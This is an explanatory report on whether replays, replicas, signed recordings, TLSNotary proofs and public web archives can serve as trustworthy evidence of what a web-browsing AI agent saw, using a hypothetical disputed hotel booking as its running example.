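A second agent, which can't edit the code, tests the copy against the observations and a list of pages and functions that the copy must have. If it finds a fault and the observations show the correct behavior, it reports the fault and the builder repairs it. If the observations don't show the correct behavior, the builder collects more from the real site. On a copy of the travel site Ctrip, the tests found faults in the login, destination search, favorites, booking drafts and reset function, and the system fixed all five.

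The independent test rejected the builder's work in 139 of the 219 reports where the builder's own tests had passed it. Only 39 of these rejections had clear evidence of a specific defect, and the two tests did not always examine the same version, so the builder's true error rate is uncertain.

By 9 October 2026, the collection contained 244 sites in 14 fields. Every site returned a home page, though two were blank, and Xie and colleagues had reviewed only 113 of them further. Model calls cost at least $2.63 per site on average, based on the 84 sites with cost records. Copying a site is therefore cheap enough to do for a single investigation, if the site's owner permits it.

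#### How good the copies are

Xie and colleagues compared their copies of five sites with copies from WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents build replicas together. They measured how closely 14 pages matched saved originals and separately tested functions such as searching, filling in forms and changing data. A perfect match would score 1 on each of the first three measures in this table.

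| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pixels | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| Similarity of visual structure (SSIM) | 0.790 | 0.626 |
| Overlap of words (F₁) | 0.854 | 0.262 |
| Interaction tests passed | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

WebAnything's pages looked more like the originals. Three people who did not know which system had made each copy preferred WebAnything's on 12 pages and rated the other two as ties. However, the saved originals of Apple's and ESPN's pages had display errors, and without those two sites the SSIM gap narrows to 0.805 against 0.689. The researchers also extracted the originals' text with scripts turned off and the copies' text with scripts turned on, which may have affected the word-comparison scores.

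WebHarbor did better on the interaction tests. WebAnything's copy of the Cambridge Dictionary, for example, gave no message when someone searched for a word that did not exist. The difference of four tests in 30 could easily be chance, but it shows that a better-looking copy doesn't necessarily work better.

On a different set of five sites, copies from the WebAnything collection passed 29 of 33 tests, while copies from VeriEnv passed 21. VeriEnv, described in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning*, has a coding agent clone a site, including its database, from screenshots. VeriEnv did slightly better on LinkedIn. Some of the WebAnything copies came from an existing collection, so the comparison is weak evidence about the automatic method.

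The copies are useful for training. Xie and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on 5,856 recorded runs from their sites, and its success rate on WebArena-Verified rose from 16.4% to 29.7%. On REAL, it completed 31 of 91 tasks, up from 22. Its score on WebArena-Verified's information tasks fell from 20.8% to 12.0%, mostly because of the required answer format. The same answers scored 32.3% when the researchers ignored formatting errors, so strict scoring rules can also create false negatives.

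#### What a replica can't tell us about the original

None of these scores would reveal a small mistake that matters to the hotel's customer. If the copy of a 1,000-word page shows "Non-refundable" instead of "Free cancellation", its word score is still above 0.99.

A replica also contains some invented data, such as the made-up products and stores in WebAnything's copy of Best Buy. This is fine for training, as it is for *Weblica*'s synthetic sites, because an agent can learn to use a shop even if its products don't exist.

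Suppose an investigator uses a system to build a replica of the hotel's site in September. The replica will be based on September's terms. The system may never observe what happens when a card fails or when two guests want the last room, so its code for those cases is a guess. If the replica shows a non-refundable booking after a click on the flexible rate, that result comes from the replica's code, and the hotel's server may have done something else. The system can revisit the site to fill gaps in its observations, but it can't observe how the site behaved on 3 June.

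The investigator can still use a replica to test the agent. They could put the cancellation terms below the bottom edge of the window, run the agent 50 times, and count how often it scrolls down before booking. The result would apply to the real booking only if the replica resembled the hotel's page in the ways that affect the agent.

### NovaFabric's replay modes

An investigator who runs an agent again without a replica has to decide which of its requests may reach real services. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agent runs that also signs its records, requires explicit permission for most of them. In the October 2026 version that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes, there are five replay modes:

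| Mode | Runs the agent's program again? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | Inspect the record |
| Semantic | No | Score the recorded responses by the similarity of their text |
| Exact | No | Report whether the run has the fixed software versions and seeds needed for an exact repeat |
| Mocked | Yes | Run the program with saved model responses and tool results |
| Intervention (experimental) | Yes | Change a recorded response and see what follows |

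Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September 2026 paper on NovaFabric describes exact and semantic replay as modes that run the agent again with a live model, so a claim that a session "passed exact replay" is hard to interpret without the version number.

Mocked replay is the most useful mode for repeating a session that bought something. In the September evaluation, it returned saved model responses in all ten scenarios without contacting a model. But it did not yet return saved tool results, so tool calls went to live services if permissions allowed them. Only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion.

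The October version can also return saved results for Python tools that a developer has marked and for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the evaluation with these changes. Mocked replay stops when a call has no saved answer. A permissive setting lets it continue, but this can send some model requests to the live provider.

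NovaFabric sorts calls it can't answer from the record by what they might change. Most of these calls can run live only after the person running the replay sets an option. The hotel examples in this table are illustrations.

| Class of call | Option that allows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | None needed | Adding up a price |
| Read-only | `--allow-readonly` | Looking up a rate |
| Write, whether or not repeating it is safe | `--allow-mutating` | Adding a note to a booking |
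| External side effect | `--allow-external-side-effects` | Paying for a room |
| Unknown | `--allow-unknown-mutation` | Any MCP call |

A settings file can also forbid particular calls, and this overrides both the options and the permissive setting.

The last row of the table is a problem for browser agents because NovaFabric treats every MCP call as unknown, and many agents operate their browser through MCP. For these agents, opening "Rate details" and clicking "Reserve" are in the same class, so an investigator who sets the option to allow one also allows the other.

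Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists several other limits. Mocked replay needs the command that started the program, and some ways of recording a run don't save it. For some tools, the default recording level keeps only a hash of each result, which the replay can't turn back into an answer. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but does not block them. If the agent's program contacts the hotel outside the calls that NovaFabric intercepts, it could still book a room. The investigator can prevent this by disconnecting the computer from the network before starting the replay.

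## When can a replay be believed as evidence?

An investigator can replay the hotel booking on an offline computer without buying anything, but the hotel may not accept the replay as evidence. If the replayed room page shows "Free cancellation", the hotel could object that the replay software put the page together wrongly. It could also claim that the saved files are false, because the agent's vendor made them and benefits if the hotel takes the blame.

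The investigator can check whether the replay shows what the recorder saved by comparing the replay with the recording and with screenshots from the session. To check whether the hotel's server sent what the recorder saved, they need to know who made the files, when, and whether anyone else can confirm the contents.

### Pages that never existed

Missing files are the easiest replay fault to notice, at least when a missing picture leaves a gap. It is harder to notice that parts of a page were captured at different times. A public archive's crawler may save a page's HTML one day and its images weeks later. On replay, the archive usually picks the capture of each part that is closest in time, but it labels the whole page with the date of the HTML.

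*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) describes a weather forecast page that the Wayback Machine dates to 9 December 2004. Of the page's 128 embedded parts, the archive never captured 34. It captured the others between 1.8 months before the page and 8.1 years after it. The icons for clouds and a chance of rain date from about ten hours after the page. The satellite picture shows clear weather because the archive captured it nine months later, so no visitor in 2004 saw this combination.

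Ainsworth and colleagues call a part temporally coherent if we can show that it existed in its saved form when the archive captured the main page. Their test uses three times: T₀, when the archive captured the main page; T, when it captured the part; and L, the "Last-Modified" date, when the part last changed according to its server. If L ≤ T₀ < T, the part already had its saved form at T₀, so it is coherent even if the archive captured it years later. These are their rules for a part with a single relevant capture:

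| Capture of the part | Last-Modified date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the page | Any or none | Coherent |
| After the page | On or before the page's capture | Coherent |
| After the page | After the page's capture | Not coherent |
| After the page | None | Probably not coherent |
| Before the page | Any | Possibly coherent |
| Before the page | None | Probably not coherent |

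The rules treat a missing date as a bad sign because it normally means the server generated the file on request. A hotel's rate response would probably have no such date. If a public archive captured the room page on 1 June and the rate response on 20 June, the replay could show the 20 June terms beside the 1 June description, with the whole page dated 1 June.

*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) reports that at most 38.7% of the archived pages studied were temporally coherent, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Taking missing parts from other archives made pages slightly more complete but less coherent.

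A recording from the agent's own browser should be much more reliable, since the browser normally fetches all the parts of a page within seconds. It can still mix parts from different times if the browser used cached files, or if an investigator fills a gap in the recording from a public archive. Even a few seconds can matter, because Ainsworth and colleagues found that parts captured within seconds of a page do not always belong with it. In the hotel case, the terms may have changed 0.8 seconds before the click.

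The browser can also be newer than the page. Automation tools such as Puppeteer use a current version of Chromium by default, so a page from 2010 runs in a browser that did not exist when the page's developers tested it. If someone reopens the hotel recording in ten years, a change in how browsers work could hide a panel or move a button.

### Current content in an old page

When address rewriting misses a request, an archived page can load content from the live web, such as the hotel's latest terms. *Client-side Reconstruction of Composite Mementos Using ServiceWorker* (Alam, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that uses a service worker to prevent this.

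People can exploit these leaks deliberately. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated this in *Rewriting History* (2017), using a 2011 capture of the Reuters home page in the Wayback Machine. The archived page still requested content from a domain that nobody owned anymore. The researchers bought the domain and served new content from it, so anyone who opened the capture saw a false headline and picture, even though the archive's stored files had not changed. They switched the content off once they had confirmed that the method worked.

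Lerner's dissertation describes a study of captures of 2,692 sites that had been among the 500 most popular in at least one year. For 73% of the sites, someone could have changed how a capture looked by at least one of the methods studied. Some methods required preparation before the capture, but for 38% of the sites, someone could have taken control of a whole page afterwards without any preparation. In most cases, only the owner of a particular domain could do it.

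Lerner also examined 840 captures cited in 991 US legal documents. Of the captures, 57 (about 7%) could load live content, and 37 of those 57 would have allowed someone to control the whole page. Lerner found no reason to believe that anyone had altered the evidence in these cases.

The Internet Archive responded by telling browsers not to load outside content into its captures. It also began showing visitors when it captured each part of a page, which makes it easier to detect a page that mixes parts from different times, like the weather forecast.

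These measures did not solve the problem. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested eight public archives with web pages they had built. In seven of them, a site owner who had prepared a page in advance could later change how its capture looked. The exception was Archive.Today, which saves the finished page without working scripts. TU Braunschweig (2025), the university of two of the researchers, explains that code left in the capture loads new content when someone opens it, so what the viewer sees can change while the stored capture stays the same.

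An investigator can rule out live content by replaying a private recording offline. The replay may still differ from the original session in other ways, so the investigator needs to check it against something from that session.

### Comparing each step with its screenshot

The screenshots the harness took during the original session are usually the best available check on the replay. The investigator sets up the browser as it was in that session, repeats the recorded actions, and takes a new screenshot at each point where the harness took one. The investigator compares each new screenshot with the original, starting with the room, dates, price, terms and "Reserve" button.

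A single similarity score for the whole image could hide a change in the terms, as it could with a replica site. The word "Non-refundable" might occupy 120×16 pixels. A 728×90 pixel banner advertisement is 34 times as large, so a different advertisement could affect the score far more than different terms. It is better to compare the important areas separately, read the words in both images, and then list and explain the other differences.

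If the replay's screenshot differs from the original, the investigator should look in the recording for the response that supplied the differing text. Suppose the original screenshot shows "Free cancellation" and the replay shows "Non-refundable". If the recording contains both versions, the replay may have loaded the later one too early, and returning the responses in their recorded order could fix it. If the recording contains only "Non-refundable", the recorder may have missed a message or someone may have altered one of the files, and the replay alone can't show which.

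If the images match at every step, the replay has reproduced what was visible at those moments. The investigator can read text outside the screenshots directly from the saved response, which avoids most replay faults. If the vendor saved hashes of the model's inputs, they allow a stricter check on what the harness passed to the model.

A match doesn't show that the recording is genuine, because the vendor normally makes both the recording and the screenshots. Someone who wanted to deceive the customer could alter both.

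### What a hash, a signature and a timestamp prove

A draft specification by Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, in *WACZ Signing and Verification*, describes how to make a saved recording harder to alter without detection. Suppose the vendor packages the hotel session as a WACZ file at 14:09 on 3 June, about four minutes after the booking. The software calculates a hash of each file in the package and lists the hashes in a manifest called `datapackage.json`. It then calculates a hash of the manifest and signs it. The result goes into another small file, shown here with invented, shortened values:

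```
{
  "path": "datapackage.json",
  "hash": "sha256:7c1e...",
  "signedData": {
    "hash": "sha256:7c1e...",
    "created": "2026-06-03T14:09:02Z",
    "software": "example-recorder",
    "version": "1.0",
    "signature": "MEUCIQ...",
    "domain": "records.vendor.example",
    "domainCert": "...",
    "timeSignature": "MIIC...",
    "timestampCert": "..."
  }
}
```

The hashes form a chain. If someone changes "Non-refundable" to "Free cancellation" in the WARC file, the file no longer matches its hash in the manifest. If they update the manifest too, it no longer matches the signed hash. An unbroken chain therefore shows that the files haven't changed since the vendor signed them, but not that they were accurate at the time.

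The signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved the manifest. In the example, the vendor's key has a certificate for `records.vendor.example`. A certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust to verify control of domains, issued the certificate after confirming that the applicant controlled that domain. This connects the recording to the vendor, so the vendor can't easily deny having made it.

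The specification also has an anonymous format, which the ArchiveWeb.page extension uses. It includes the public key needed to check the signature but no information about the key's owner. If the customer made the recording with this extension, an investigator would need another way to connect the key to the customer.

The "created" date comes from the signer's own software, so the signer could set it to any time. The vendor therefore sends the signature to a timestamp server run by someone else, which adds the current time and signs the result, following the internet standard RFC 3161. This shows that the signature, and so the files it covers, existed by that time. The person checking the package also confirms that the "created" date is within ten minutes of the timestamp.

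A timestamp shows only that the recording existed by a certain time. The vendor could have edited the recorded room page at 14:07 and still received a valid timestamp at 14:09. An early timestamp is still valuable in the hotel dispute because it rules out any change made after the customer complained, weeks later. The vendor had much more reason to alter the recording after the complaint than in the first four minutes. The anonymous format has no field for a timestamp, so the customer would have to obtain one separately.

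Software that checks these proofs may not distinguish an intact record from a trustworthy one. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that anyone can set up a timestamp server and sign timestamps showing any time they like. NovaFabric therefore marks a timestamp as "unanchored" unless the person checking it has supplied a trusted authority for the server's certificate. NovaFabric's exported evidence files also include the key that checks their signatures. A successful check shows only that the file is consistent, because someone who replaced the whole file could include their own key. The investigator needs to get the vendor's key from another source.

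The checking software can also have faults. Before version 0.107, NovaFabric could accept a timestamp whose signature it was unable to verify. A report that a recording "passed" should therefore state which version of the software was used and which authorities it trusted.

Journalists have used signed recordings. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) describes an Associated Press article that includes an archived tweet, saved and signed by Starling Lab, a research group that works on verifying digital records. Even if the tweet's author deletes it, a reader can check that Starling Lab's server made the recording at the stated time. The reader still has to trust that Starling Lab recorded what Twitter (now X) displayed.

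#### Where to keep the hashes

Hashes offer less protection if they are stored only beside the files, because an archive that alters a page can also replace its hash. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) illustrates such alteration with a fictional archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback". In July 2017 it captures a NASA page about carbon dioxide levels, and by October the archived page has different content.

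*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes publishing the hashes on the web and asking several independent archives to save them. Someone who altered the page would also have to alter those copies to hide the change. The framework can publish one file of hashes for each page or combine the hashes of many pages in a block. Verification was 4.46 times faster with blocks.

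The hotel's customer could do the same with a single hash of the recording. Publishing the hash would not reveal the booking details, and an independent copy of it from June would show that the recording already existed then. The customer would have to keep the original recording unchanged, because removing a card number or opening and resaving the file could change the hash.

An investigator should hash the saved files and use screenshots to check the replayed page. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) concluded that the common practice of hashing an item repeatedly to confirm that nobody has altered it doesn't work for pages in public archives. When it replays a page, an archive may add its own banner, rewrite addresses or fetch a different copy of an image, and any of these changes the hash even if the stored capture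 is the same.

A WACZ viewer that downloads only one page from a large file can't calculate the hash of a WARC file it hasn't fully loaded. The specification lets it check each downloaded record against a hash in the index instead. This can confirm that the room page's record is intact without checking the rest of the session.

### What the operator can leave out

A signature covers only what is in the file. Suppose the hotel agent ran twice. In the first run, it opened "Rate details" and received the non-refundable terms before the browser crashed. In the second run, it booked the room without opening the panel. If the vendor hands over only the second recording, every hash, signature and timestamp can be valid, but the customer won't learn that the agent had already received the terms.

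Some omissions are accidental. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that if the recorder fails, NovaFabric normally logs the error and lets the agent continue. This is sensible for a business that depends on the agent, but a completed booking can then have an incomplete record. Signing is also optional, so a missing signature doesn't show that someone removed one.

NovaFabric can add each signed session to an append-only log, whose entries together determine a single hash, the root. Removing or changing an old entry changes the root. But the vendor could replace the entire log with a new, internally consistent one, unless someone outside the company has a copy of an earlier root.

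A vendor can make omissions easier to detect by giving the customer a numbered receipt when each session starts and the hash of the finished recording when it ends. If the customer has receipts 81, 82 and 83 but the vendor produces recordings for only 81 and 83, the customer knows to ask for 82. This method can't reveal an action that the recorder never captured or a session for which the vendor issued no receipt.

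### Why an encrypted connection leaves no proof

Encrypting web traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security) doesn't give the browser evidence of what the hotel sent that it can show to anyone else. The hotel's server identifies itself with a certificate, which lets the browser confirm for itself where the data came from.

At the start of a connection, the server proves that it has the private key for its certificate, and the server and browser agree on secret session keys. They use these keys to encrypt their messages and to calculate a short authentication code for each one. When the browser receives a message with a valid code, the message must have come from the server, since only the server and browser have the keys and the browser did not write it.

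Saving the encrypted traffic and the keys with the hotel recording would not prove to an outsider what the hotel sent. The browser's operator has access to the same keys and could have written "Free cancellation", encrypted it and calculated a valid authentication code.

Kreymer and colleagues say that for this reason a signed WACZ file can't guarantee what a server sent. Readers have to trust the program that made the recording, or a third party that observed and signed it. One possible solution they mention is signed exchanges, a format in which the website signs its own content. But the website has to support the format, and the hotel may see little benefit in giving customers evidence they could use against it.

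### How TLSNotary tries to supply the proof

TLSNotary is an open-source protocol that lets someone prove what a website sent without the website's cooperation. Another party, the verifier, takes part in the connection. According to TLSNotary, the verifier and the browser's side, called the prover, each hold only a share of the session keys. They encrypt the request together using secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result from their secrets without revealing those secrets to each other. Because the prover never has the complete keys during this process, it can't make up a reply and pass it off as the server's.

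The prover can then reveal part of the reply and keep the rest private. In the hotel case, the prover could reveal the room, rate and cancellation terms but not the guest's name or card number. The hotel's server would receive an ordinary connection from the prover's computer.

A future judge can't take part in a hotel booking, so an independent notary would have to act as the verifier while the booking is made. According to TLSNotary, a notary sees only encrypted data and does not learn which server the prover contacts, but it can see the time, the length of the requests and replies, the number of round trips and the encryption method. The judge has to trust that the notary did not help the prover, because together they would have all the shares of the keys and could forge a reply.

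The main drawback is that the prover and verifier have to exchange orders of magnitude more data than the server sends. If the factor were 100, the 697 KB of JavaScript on a median desktop home page would require about 70 MB. A 2 KB response with the hotel's rate and terms would require only 200 KB, so it makes sense to prove just the responses that matter. The method also needs several rounds of communication, which according to TLSNotary makes it sensitive to network delays. A delay could change the session if the hotel's price refreshes while the agent waits.

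In April, TLSNotary (2026) described a newer proxy mode, in which the verifier forwards the encrypted traffic between the prover and the server. The prover later shows that the revealed text matches the forwarded traffic. According to PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, this mode is simpler and faster but requires more trust. The server also receives the connection from the verifier's network address, so a hotel that varies its prices by location might send a different page.

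TLSNotary was still under development in 2026. According to its roadmap, PSE planned a production-ready version for the second half of the year and had paused work on supporting TLS 1.3, the latest version of the encryption standard.

Even a perfect TLSNotary proof would cover only the data the server sent. It would not show whether the terms were visible on the page or whether the harness passed them to the model. Someone also has to set it up before the session, so neither the customer nor the vendor could add it after the dispute began.

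### Public archives as independent witnesses

Public archives are useful in a dispute because they normally have no stake in the result. If the Wayback Machine captured the hotel's cancellation policy on 2 June, neither the customer nor the vendor made that copy. But the copy shows only what the archive's crawler received.

In US federal courts, someone who presents a web page as evidence must authenticate it, which means providing enough support for a finding that the page is what they claim. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted Wayback Machine captures after an Internet Archive employee explained how the archive works and compared the printouts with its records. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to treat an archived page as beyond reasonable question without such support.

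A witness does not always have to appear in person, because since December 2017 the federal rules have allowed a qualified person to certify certain electronic records in writing. The Internet Archive provides a standard affidavit confirming that a printout is a true copy of its records. The affidavit states that a page's HTML and its other files may have different capture dates, so it does not resolve problems like the one with the weather forecast.

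Authentication lets a court consider the page but doesn't establish how much weight it deserves. Lerner and colleagues advise people who rely on the Wayback Machine to have an expert evaluate the accuracy of the archived material they use. For the hotel's policy, the expert could check when each part of the page was captured and read the HTML as the archive stored it.

The expert would also have to consider whether the hotel sent the archive the same page as other visitors. Kirchner and colleagues found that site owners could make all eight archives record something different from what ordinary visitors saw. One way is to recognize the archive's crawler, which is fairly easy because most of the archives used only a few network addresses. A capture is therefore weaker evidence when it supports the site's owner, who could have influenced it.

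#### Gaps between captures

Suppose the Wayback Machine has a capture from 20 May with "Free cancellation" and one from 30 June with "Non-refundable". The terms changed between those dates, but the captures don't show whether they changed before or after the booking on 3 June. Captures from 2 and 4 June that both show "Non-refundable" would be better evidence of the terms on 3 June. Even then, the terms could have changed twice in between, or the hotel could have shown the agent a different offer.

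Many pages have no captures. The Internet Archive found that the Wayback Machine held about 72% of the web addresses in a large sample. Another 18% were still live but had never been captured, so they could disappear without a copy. The analysis counted successful status codes without checking page contents, and it did not cover smaller archives. The Wayback Machine probably holds a much smaller share of hotel pages for particular dates, since each combination of room, date and number of nights can have its own address.

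#### Publishers that block archive crawlers

Some news publishers now stop the Wayback Machine from saving their pages. In January 2026, the journalism publication Nieman Lab reported that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. had restricted the Wayback Machine's access. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes a Times spokesperson, who said the archive gives AI companies access to the newspaper's articles without permission. The Guardian's narrower restrictions leave its regional home pages and topic pages in the archive.

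The number of restrictions then grew. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that in May, Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local US news outlets limiting the archive's access.

In a page last updated in June 2026, the Internet Archive says it limits how fast visitors can load pages and watches for automated copying. It also quotes Andrew Deck, one of the Nieman Lab reporters, who said that many publishers had acted as a precaution and none could point to direct evidence that an AI company had taken their articles through the Wayback Machine. The publishers' decisions seem to rest more on fear of copying than on known cases, though such copying may still have happened.

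Publishers who want to keep all archives out have to do more than ask crawlers to stay away in a robots.txt file. The archives that Kirchner and colleagues tested either did not request this file or did not follow it when someone asked them to save a page. The New York Times lists one of the Internet Archive's crawlers in its robots.txt file and also actively blocks the Internet Archive's crawlers.

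These restrictions most hurt someone checking an agent that reads the news. Suppose an agent summarizes a local newspaper article, and the newspaper later edits it without saying so. If no archive has a copy, the person checking the summary may have only the edited article and the operator's own recording. Hotels can block crawlers in the same way, so the customer can't assume that a public archive has captured even a general cancellation policy.

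### Weighing the evidence in the hotel dispute

Suppose the vendor provides a recording with a valid signature and a trusted timestamp of 14:09 on 3 June. The replay matches the original screenshots at every step. It shows the terms changing from "Free cancellation" to "Non-refundable" 0.8 seconds before the agent clicked "Reserve". The hotel says that the page never changed and that the vendor made up the recording.

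The timestamp means the vendor would have had to fabricate the change within about four minutes of the booking. A person would have had little time to notice the mistake, alter the network record and screenshots consistently, and sign the result. Software could do it faster, so an investigator should ask how the recorder works and whether other recordings from that day are consistent with this one. The vendor should also provide any other runs of the same task, including failed ones.

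The hotel's own server log would be a good check. If it contains both offers at the times in the recording, the hotel's claim is very hard to believe, because the hotel is unlikely to have faked evidence against itself. A log with only the non-refundable offer would support the hotel, but the hotel could have left something out too. If the hotel refuses to provide the log, whether the page changed remains an open question.

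The customer may also have a confirmation email from the hotel. Many companies add a DKIM signature to their messages, which lets others check that the company's mail system signed the text. Unlike TLS, this uses a private key that the recipient doesn't have, so the customer could not forge the signature. To check it, the investigator needs the original message and the company's public key, which may be unavailable after some months. If the email says "Non-refundable", a valid signature would be strong evidence of what the hotel confirmed after the booking, but the page could still have shown different terms a few seconds earlier.

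How much to trust a recording also depends on whom it helps. If the vendor's recording showed "Non-refundable" from the moment the page loaded, it would suggest that the vendor's own agent made the mistake. The vendor would have little reason to fabricate that, so the customer could reasonably accept it with fewer outside checks than a recording that blames the hotel.
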